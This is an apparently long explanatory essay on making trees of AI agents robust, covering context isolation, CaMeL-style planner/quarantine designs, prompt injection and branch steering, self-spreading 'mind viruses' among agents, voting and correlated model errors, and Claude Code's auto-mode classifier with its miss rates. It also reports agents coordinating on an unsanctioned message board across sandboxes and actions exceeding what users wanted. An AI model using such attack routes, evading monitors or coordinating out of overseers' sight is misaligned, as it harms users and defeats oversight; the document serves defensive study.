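| Method | Accuracy | Loss when the user suggests a wrong answer |
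|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 9.2 points |

Separate contexts cost 4.2 points when nobody was misleading the model, and more than halved the loss when somebody was. If a share *s* of questions comes with a wrong suggestion, the two methods are equally accurate when

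86.0 − 21.3*s* = 81.8 − 9.2*s*,

or when *s* is about 35 per cent. Few trees would meet misleading text that often, so the case for isolation has to rest on some errors doing much more harm than others.

The middle row suggests that the protection came from hiding the user's remark. Splitting the question while leaving the remark in view made the model more suggestible than ordinary reasoning did. The remaining loss of 9.2 points probably comes from the two copies that still read the whole question, one to split it and the other to give the final answer.

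A second test showed no such benefit. Radhakrishnan and colleagues arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always "A", which might bias the model toward choosing "A". Scores fell by 1.2 points with ordinary reasoning and rose by 2.1 with separate contexts, a difference they attributed to noise.

They also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning to see how often its final answer changed. It changed for 9.6 per cent of questions with ordinary reasoning and 33.6 per cent with separate contexts. They counted the higher rate in favour of separate contexts, because it means the written steps show how the model really reached its answer. In a tree, the same reliance on written steps would make a corrupted sub-answer more damaging.

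Some of the accuracy loss looks like a small-scale version of the translator's problem. The model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and asked it again without fixing it.

All of this evidence comes from one model in 2023, and a user's mistaken hunch is much milder than the supplier's passage. Tests on newer models have used something closer to that passage, called prompt injection, which is text placed in a document or web page to take control of the model reading it. In these tests, isolation has prevented systems from completing anywhere from almost none to all of their tasks, depending on how much information the isolated model needed about the text it could not read.

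### A planner that never reads the documents

Prompt injection matters most for agents, models that can use tools to send emails, edit files or make payments. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that current models can reliably follow this rule while remaining free to do anything a user might ask, so they recommend designs that restrict the agent.

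One of their designs gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which may answer only yes or no. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A malicious file can get itself included with the invoices, but it can't affect how other copies read other files or change where the email goes.

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed a more general design that uses two models. A privileged model receives the user's instructions, makes the plan and controls the tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address, ordinary software stores it under a label, and the privileged model can have a message sent to that label without seeing the address. The label works like a closed reference in meta-execution, though here one model reads the whole document.

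CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops this idea by having the privileged model write a complete program before anything opens the data. As Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, an interpreter then enforces explicit limits on what the program may access. For the bridge, a system of this kind might work as follows:

1. The city asks for a check of the steel and a report to its chief engineer. The planner reads this request and nothing else.
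2. The planner writes a program. It gets the required strength from the design calculations and the strength of each batch from the supplier's document, compares them, and emails the chief engineer a list of any weak batches.
3. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
4. At the line about the supplier's document, the interpreter gives a quarantined model the document and one question. The model returns twelve numbers.
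5. The interpreter tags each value with its origin. Before it sends anything, it checks the tags against rules about where data may go. One rule might stop confidential calculations from reaching the supplier, and another might stop the supplier's document from providing an email address.
6. The interpreter compares the numbers and sends the report.

The planner never reads the supplier's passage and writes the whole program before anyone opens the document, so the passage can't add a step, cancel the check on the foundations or send the report to somebody else. This holds even if the passage completely takes over the quarantined model, so the guarantee doesn't depend on judging which texts are persuasive.

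The rules in the fifth step are necessary because a fixed program can still carry the wrong data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a corrupted quarantined model that copies the user's notes into a reply, which the program then sends. Tags can prevent this, but tags that follow only the data do not protect every program. Suppose a program sends a supplier either "accepted" or "please call us", depending on a confidential figure. Neither message contains the figure, but the supplier learns something about it from which message arrives.

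### A false answer in the right form

The passage can still make the quarantined model return 370 for the batch that reached 310, as it could with a filter that let only numbers through. The rules about data don't stop this, because the number came from the expected document and is going to a permitted place. The interpreter then reports to the chief engineer that all twelve batches pass.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* says that the quarantined model "can only make an answer wrong". The plan then uses that answer. This limit rules out most of the serious harm for an email assistant, but it helps much less with the bridge, where the danger is a wrong answer.

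Foerster and colleagues describe the gap in terms of two kinds of security. Control-flow integrity means that only the planner decides which steps can run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that untrusted text can't manipulate the values used in those steps. Using two models guarantees control-flow integrity but not data-flow security.

The gap is wider when a program has branches. Suppose the planner knows suppliers sometimes replace weak batches, so it includes the instruction "if the supplier has replaced a batch, leave it out of the comparison". A single false "yes" then removes the weak batch from the comparison. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among steps the planner has already written rather than adding new ones. A planner that prepares for more situations will usually write more branches, and each may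 depend on an answer the attacker can influence.

Because the quarantined model reads the whole page, it can at least detect when a figure such as "480" is a breaking strength rather than a yield strength. But this helps only if the planner has allowed an answer such as "yield strength not stated" and decided what should happen next before the document is read.

Tags could help against a false number. They record that the verdict on the steel rests entirely on the supplier's document, so a rule could withhold approval until a second source, such as a laboratory test, supports the verdict. The tags alone would not reveal that 370 was false.

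### How much work still gets done

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, tested CaMeL with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. The agent completed 61.9 per cent of the tasks without protection and 30.9 per cent with CaMeL. To save computation, Hu and colleagues gave the planner three attempts at each program instead of the usual ten. They put CaMeL's original result at about 35 per cent, so the smaller number of attempts explains only a little of the gap.

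A program written in advance works well for a task such as "email today's schedule to my manager", but much less well for fixing a software bug, where each step depends on the result of the last. Hu and colleagues therefore designed a system with two nearly identical agents. Only the Safe Agent can act, and it can't read untrusted text. The Explore Agent reads everything and may send the Safe Agent a hint at each step, of at most 100 or 200 characters depending on the test. Because the Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far, the hint needs to contain only the information the Safe Agent lacks.

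The table compares these designs. In the bug-fixing tests, which used GPT-5.2, the untrusted text was the user's description of the bug.

| Tasks | Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No separation | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Two agents with short hints | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Bug fixing | No separation | 61.2% | 97.0% |
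| Bug fixing | Two agents with no hints | 0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | Two agents with short hints | 62.5% | 0% |

Without hints, the Safe Agent fixed nothing because it never saw the description of the bug. Messages of 100 characters restored all the lost performance. On AgentDojo, the average drop in task completion came entirely from the messaging tasks, where completion fell from 90.5 to 66.7 per cent. Completion rose in the other three groups.

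The design relies on a length limit to stop attacks while letting useful hints through. Hu and colleagues argue that this can work because an agent usually needs little information to choose its next step, while an attacker now needs a long text to turn a strong model against its task. The 280-character limit on answers in HCH is based on similar reasoning, which some measurements now support. In a small test, raising the design's limit from 50 to 200 characters increased both the number of tasks completed and the risk from attacks.

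Hu and colleagues also tried a harder attack, by an adversary who knew the design and could dictate the Explore Agent's hints. The Safe Agent also had a detector to screen the hints. It still carried out the harmful instruction in 11 of 232 tasks, or 4.7 per cent. When Hu and colleagues ran those 11 tasks another five times each, none failed again, so they attribute the failures to chance. That is reassuring for a single task but less so for a large tree. If twenty nodes each face an independent 4.7 per cent risk, at least one fails

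1 − 0.953²⁰ ≈ 0.62

of the time. CaMeL gives up many more tasks, but its guarantee against unplanned actions doesn't weaken as the number of attempts grows.

Foerster and colleagues tested whether CaMeL could work on a much less predictable task, operating a computer through its screen. An ordinary agent looks at the screen before every click, which exposes it to whatever the screen shows. In their version, the planner never sees the screen and instead writes a long program covering the situations it expects, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. While the program runs, quarantined models describe the screen and give yes-or-no answers about whether it matches the planner's predictions.

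These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. Foerster and colleagues conclude that the protected system keeps up to 57 per cent of the performance of a leading model, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeds. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection, the protected version completed 62 within five attempts but only 31 on the first. Someone using the system would also have to recognise which attempt had worked.

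The planner's quality mattered more than that of the model looking at the screen. Among nine planners tested on 17 tasks, GPT-5 did best, completing 12. The loss may therefore shrink as models get better at anticipating what could happen. It is unlikely to disappear for tasks where the next step depends on what the document says, as when the supplier's paragraph shows that the review needs a different kind of test.

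### Ideas that spread between agents

A quarantined model passes its answer to a program, but a node in a tree usually passes its answer to another model, which the answer may corrupt too. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how easily this happens. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents adopting it to pass it on. They made their viruses by having a language model repeatedly rewrite candidate texts and keeping the ones that spread best.

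In Papadopoulos and colleagues' first set of experiments, six agents worked together on a programming project. One of them had instructions to promote a cause and could only send messages. The causes ranged from love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. The researchers counted another agent as infected if, at the end, its memory file clearly promoted the cause.

The harmless causes spread among agents running nearly all the models tested. In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents began writing software to translate whale calls. AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Even where it spread, the agents seldom did anything seriously harmful. All the causes spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest.

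The second set of experiments followed a virus along a chain of agents. Two agents exchanged messages, then both lost their context and kept only their files. One of each agent's files became part of its instructions the next time it started. If the second agent was now infected, it exchanged messages with a new agent, and so on. In these experiments, Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested viruses with instructions for agents to carry out, from leaving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files.

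With these instruction viruses, the first agent infected 61 per cent of the agents it met. Later agents infected 55 per cent if they had saved the virus in their instructions, but only 17 per cent if they had saved it in another file, because they then usually forgot or ignored it at the next meeting. Since 88 per cent of infected agents used the instruction file, the average was about 50 per cent, and the rate stayed fairly steady along the chain. At 50 per cent, the number of infected agents keeps growing if each one meets more than two others.

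In a tree, this arithmetic works differently in the two directions. A node reports to only one parent, so a virus that starts six levels below the root and spreads half the time at each step would reach the root

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6 per cent

of the time. But a corrupted node that asks ten sub-questions would infect five children on average, and each of those could infect five more. A filter that checks only answers would miss this second route. The real rates in a tree should be lower, because these agents could talk freely for ten or more turns and rewrite their own instructions, while a node that may return only twelve numbers can do neither.

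The chains also provide some evidence about attractors, the self-repairing patterns that may be the main danger in a tree without an adversary. When agents passed on a cause in their own words, it often became milder but spread as well as before. One doctrine of American dominance turned into a concern about the stability of the agents' Linux computers. Others merged with the helpful personality in each agent's standard instructions. This fits the prediction that whatever survives many retellings will resemble the ordinary character of the nodes. The viruses that kept their original meaning mostly did so because they contained instructions to copy the text exactly, which is much easier for language models than for people.

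#### What limited the spread

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped almost all infections. The warning still worked when Papadopoulos and colleagues searched for new viruses to overcome it, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the virus. This supports the suggestion that a tree's builders should warn the person they copy. However, the warning described the exact pattern the agents were about to meet. The supplier's passage doesn't ask anyone to repeat it, so a warning about self-spreading ideas might not help the contractor leaf.

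Agents with work to do were harder to infect than idle ones, mainly because infected agents focused on their task and did not pass the virus on. Agents also trusted messages less when the messages appeared to come from a social network. In a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the same search method produced no virus that spread well, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found no very successful virus on the real site.

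Resistance to the viruses varied between models in ways that general ability doesn't explain. In the chains, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every virus, even when the virus was in its own instructions, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the instruction viruses as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A tree made from copies of one model would therefore be either well protected or badly exposed throughout.

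Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited" for four reasons:

- A virus with a particular aim takes effort to make and may not work on other models.
- An attacker rarely needs one, since corrupting a single agent often gives access to the whole computer.
- Harmful viruses have to overcome a model's safety training, which developers are already strengthening for other reasons.
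- Simple defences such as the warning work well.

The second reason is weaker for a tree than for today's teams of agents. If only the leaves read outside documents and only the root reports to the city, an attacker can reach the root only through the nodes between them. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect similar arrangements inside companies, where the agent with the important permissions may be several steps from the outside world. They also note that their search was basic and aimed mainly at two models, so a determined attacker might do better.

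Isolation must also hold in practice. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conducted for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. They did so even though they were running in separate sandboxes, according to a summary of the same title by Greenblatt (2026).

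### The cost in computation

Splitting work between contexts also takes more computation, usually measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans a search and starts several others, each working in its own context and reporting back. A single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a system of several agents about 15 times as many. Dividing the work therefore takes nearly four times as many tokens as giving it to one agent.

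The system did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal research test, whereas separate contexts lowered accuracy in the 2023 result. Much of the gain may come from using more tokens. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. The research tasks also divide up easily. Anthropic's example is listing the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, where an agent looking up one company needs no information about the others. Anthropic considers the approach a poor fit for work in which agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, which includes most programming.

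The lead agent's instructions also had to be specific. When early versions gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one agent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each of the others an objective, an answer format, advice on sources and clear limits to the task. A tree that relies on isolation can't add such detail freely, because each detail also reveals more to the node about the question above it.

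The overhead of quarantine depends on the design. Hu and colleagues' two agents cost about twice as much as one on the bug-fixing tasks. Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, but a related design, Fides, used 29.6 times as many. Fides calls the planner before every action, and the planner processes the whole history again each time.

Anthropic gave its agents separate contexts for speed and thoroughness. The lead agent writes the final report from the other agents' findings, so a web page that misleads one agent can still affect the report.

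## Voting and answer screening in language-model systems

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In 2025, leading language models working alone rarely got beyond five or six disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that combines isolation, answer filtering and redundancy. Using a small model, MAKER solved the 20-disk version without a mistake.

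### One move per agent

For each move, MAKER goes through these steps:

1. A fresh copy of the model receives the rules, a strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. It sees nothing else of the earlier work.
2. The copy replies with one move and the resulting positions.
3. Software discards the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. More copies answer the same question until one answer has three more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the new positions match.
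5. The winning positions go to the next agent.

The third step relies on signs of confusion. In one case, a copy wrongly treated a disk underneath another as movable. It therefore found three legal moves where the strategy should have left only one, and kept rechecking until it ran out of space. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 per cent of the time, while shorter ones were wrong roughly one time in 1,000.

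Discarding long replies hardly changed the average error rate because they were so rare. The filter did more to reduce the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent and occurred once in 1,000 replies, this would happen in about one step in a million. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such steps when they accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and the strict filter removed some of the excess.

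This kind of filter is suited to catching accidental errors. A contractor leaf can believe the supplier's passage without being confused. Its false report that all twelve batches pass would then be short and in the right format, so it could get through the filter.

The run needed at least three replies per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. The shortest reply in the first round of voting had 256 tokens, so the model probably wrote over 800 million tokens. Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini because they expected it to cost thousands of dollars less than the other commercial models they considered. Some of those models made fewer mistakes, but even with a model that made none, the researchers would have paid its higher price for each of the million moves.

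### Why a lead of three or four is enough

Suppose each reply is right with probability *p*, all wrong replies are the same, and voting stops when one answer is *k* votes ahead. Swapping right and wrong in any sequence of votes that the right answer wins gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins. With *k* at 3, for example, the sequence "right, wrong, right, right, right" has probability p⁴(1 − p), and the swapped sequence has probability p(1 − p)⁴. The first is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as the second.

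In general, the winner always has exactly *k* more votes than the loser, so the ratio for every such pair is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ. The right answer therefore wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

A task with *s* steps succeeds only if the right answer wins every time. If the steps are independent, the probability of this is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With *p* at 0.99 and a lead of three, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps, so a run of 1,048,575 steps has about a 34 per cent chance of being perfect. With a lead of four, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps, and that chance rises to about 99 per cent. The model in the experiment was more reliable than this. At one error in 1,000, a lead of three gives a perfect run about 99.9 per cent of the time.

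Requiring a larger lead adds few replies. At 99 per cent reliability, each vote added to the lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. A lead of four takes an average of 4.1 replies per step. Unlike the majority of three described earlier, which always uses three votes, this rule needs extra votes only when the copies disagree.

Splitting the task into small steps keeps the cost down. If each agent had to make several moves, two replies would match only if every move matched. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, at 99 per cent reliability per move, giving each agent 100 moves would multiply the cost by about 2.7, and giving each 1,000 would multiply it by about 23,000.

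### One step that misleads most copies

The calculation assumes that most copies get each step right. The table shows what happens if copies are right only 40 per cent of the time on one of the 1,048,575 steps.

| Lead required | Perfect run if every step is 99% reliable | Perfect run if one step is only 40% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 34% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 16.3% |
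| 5 | 99.99% | 11.6% |
| 10 | practically 100% | 1.7% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four helps because it prevents random errors on the other million steps. Beyond four, a larger lead only makes the wrong answer more certain to win the step containing the supplier's passage. If that passage sways 90 per cent of copies, the right answer reaches a four-vote lead first about once in 6,600 attempts.

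The number of votes would also look normal if manipulation had misled most of the copies. If voting continues until one answer leads by four, it takes five votes on average whether 90 per cent of the copies are right or 90 per cent are wrong, and sixteen if they are evenly split. Investigating unusually long rounds of voting would therefore find the difficult questions but miss the most successful manipulation.

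A trial run probably wouldn't reveal the bad step either. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found none that it got wrong both times. This is good evidence that accidental errors rarely recur on the same step. But if only one step in the whole task misled most copies of the model, a sample of 10,000 would include it less than 1 per cent of the time.

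One step in the full run was much harder than the rest, for no obvious reason, and took 18 votes. The copies that got it wrong had misread the order of the disks on one peg. They treated disk 14 as the top disk when it was really disk 2, and moved disk 13 there. Some then wrote disk 13 at the start of the list for that peg and others at the end, so votes for the same wrong move went to two different answers. But copies swayed by the supplier's passage would all report that twelve batches pass, so their votes would not split.

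Both wrong answers also left a larger disk on top of a smaller one, which the puzzle's rules forbid, so a few lines of code could have rejected them. This kind of check cannot detect that 370 should have been 310, because no such rule excludes 370.

The agents' inputs contained only fixed instructions and the results of earlier moves, and nobody was trying to mislead them. Each agent had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise unless the previous agent had just moved it, in which case it had to make the only legal move with another disk. Because this strategy was supplied, the agents didn't have to work out how to divide up the task. Meyerson and colleagues point out that a program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether models can carry out a long plan, separately from whether models can devise one.

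In a smaller experiment, agents multiplied large numbers by repeatedly splitting each problem in two, voting on how to split it and then on how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of pairs of six-digit numbers. This is much closer to a tree of questions, though people rarely disagree about the answer to a multiplication problem.

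### Do different models make different mistakes?

All of MAKER's votes came from one model and differed only because of random sampling. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) calls this *stochastic redundancy*. It corrects random errors but not mistakes that every copy of the model makes, so the obvious remedy is to ask models from different developers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested how much this helps with multiple-choice questions. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from one public leaderboard and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong on the first set, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the second set, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent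 of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

On the first leaderboard, two models from the same developer matched about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Matching rose more with accuracy, by 5.5 points for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy. Replacing a weak voter with a better one may therefore make the panel less independent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a more careful measure. Accurate models often agree simply because they are both right, so the measure compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would. It is

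(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

Zero means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose each question has four options and both models give the right one an average probability of 80 per cent. If their errors were independent, they would agree on the right answer 64 per cent of the time and on the same wrong answer another 1.3 per cent, for a total of 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree 80 per cent of the time, the measure is

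(0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42.

(The measure counts agreement using the probabilities that the models give to each option, so a near tie doesn't count as complete disagreement.)

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models were more alike, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

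Similarity between models affects filters too. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct, without showing them the solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen judge accepted 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. An inspecting node may therefore be most lenient towards the mistakes it would have made itself. The study shows only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

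### What a panel's agreement is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent a panel's judgements are by asking nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The formula given earlier for the effective number of votes makes nine such judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

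The right answer in this test was the one most of 100 people chose. Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority opinions. But panels have also done poorly on questions with clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models judge whether answers were correct, and tested all ten possible panels of three from its five best models. The table compares each panel with the best single model in the same test.

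| Test | Models voting | Accuracy of the majority | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, first set of sentences | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second set of sentences | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing an explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| *SLMJury*, best panel | 3 | 89.61% | 89.55% |

Comparing the majority vote with the best single model is a little unfair to voting, because someone with a new kind of question may not know which model is best. On Kohli's first set, the nine models averaged about 67.5 per cent. The majority did 4.5 points better than that, which is still a small gain for nine times the computation.

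The evidence is mixed on whether choosing unrelated models helps. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.24 between the errors of different judges, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for judges that differed only in their random training seed. Ten different judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. But *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found no advantage. Pairs of models descended from the same base model gave the same wrong answer 42.0 per cent of the time, compared with 43.9 per cent for unrelated pairs. The paper compared only ten related pairs with 26 unrelated ones, so the small difference means little.

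A panel can be more useful for flagging doubtful answers than for choosing the answer. On Kohli's first set, all the models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were right on 290 of those. If a tree accepted only unanimous answers and sent the rest to a person who always got them right, it would accept 29 wrong answers, compared with 280 under majority voting. But the person would have to answer 681 questions, and the 29 remaining errors would be on questions where no model disagreed.

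The way a tree passes votes upwards also affects its accuracy. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers reporting to three leads, who report to a supervisor. Suppose each worker is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently. If the supervisor sees all nine votes, the majority is wrong 0.09 per cent of the time. If each lead passes on only its group's majority, the figure rises to 0.23 per cent, because four wrong votes can win when they are split evenly between two groups. The leads can avoid this loss by reporting how many workers voted each way.

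Failures that workers share affect accuracy far more than whether the supervisor receives all nine votes or only each group's majority. If 1 per cent of questions mislead each worker 90 per cent of the time, the supervisor is wrong about 1.1 per cent of the time with all nine votes and 1.2 per cent with only the majorities.

These measurements suggest that a passage built on a common misconception has a good chance of misleading most of nine different models. But they all concern ordinary mistakes, so they don't measure how often one supplier's passage would mislead all nine.

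### Checking what goes out and what comes back

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a deployed system that can hand parts of a task to sub-agents and checks the work passed to and from them. It normally asks the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a mode in which models screen these actions instead.

A first check scans whatever the agent reads, including files, web pages and program output. If something looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the agent receives a warning along with the text. A second check, the classifier, judges actions before the agent carries them out. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs on the side of blocking, and examines the action more carefully only if that decision is to block. Some actions, such as reading files and editing files in the user's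 project, skip the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. The supplier's passage therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and neither can the arguments of an agent misled by it. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the classifier did worse at catching unauthorised actions. But without that information, the classifier can't tell whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" looked up the name or made it up.

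Anthropic confirms that the classifier runs both when an agent delegates work and when a sub-agent returns it:

- On the way out, it checks whether the user authorised the task, and it can refuse to let the work go ahead. A sub-agent treats the lead agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so after this point an unauthorised task would look legitimate.
- On the way back, it reviews everything the sub-agent did, in case something the sub-agent read has corrupted it. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results but still passes them on.

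The outgoing check guards against a corrupted node sending questions to the nodes below it, which a filter on answers misses. The return check avoids replacing honest answers with blanks, but the lead agent still reads suspicious ones. The return check also judges the sub-agent's actions rather than the truth of its answer. If the contractor leaf opens one document and reports 370 instead of 310, its record shows only that it read a file.

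Anthropic gives these error rates for the classifier's decisions about individual actions:

| Test set | Type of error | Quick check only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Harmful action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Harmful action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

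It gives no separate figures for the return check. The 17 per cent is also imprecise because it is based on only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

The second stage makes the system usable. If a task needs 50 screened actions and false alarms are independent, the quick check alone would let all 50 through only about 1 per cent of the time. With both stages, this rises to 82 per cent. A blocked action doesn't end the task, because the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, the system stops and asks the user.

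These figures look better when compared with what users do without the classifier. Users approved 93 per cent of permission requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as they received more requests. By August 2026, when Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the change for several subscription plans, users were rejecting only 3 per cent of permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them. People therefore seem to review a whole plan more carefully than a long series of small steps.

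The error rates depend heavily on the test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test of 128 ambiguous situations in which auto mode missed 81 per cent of the dangerous actions. Many of these were edits to project files, which the classifier does not check. None of Anthropic's three test sets included an attacker who could study the classifier and try again. Filters have generally stopped fewer attacks when attackers could adapt to them than fixed tests suggested. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.
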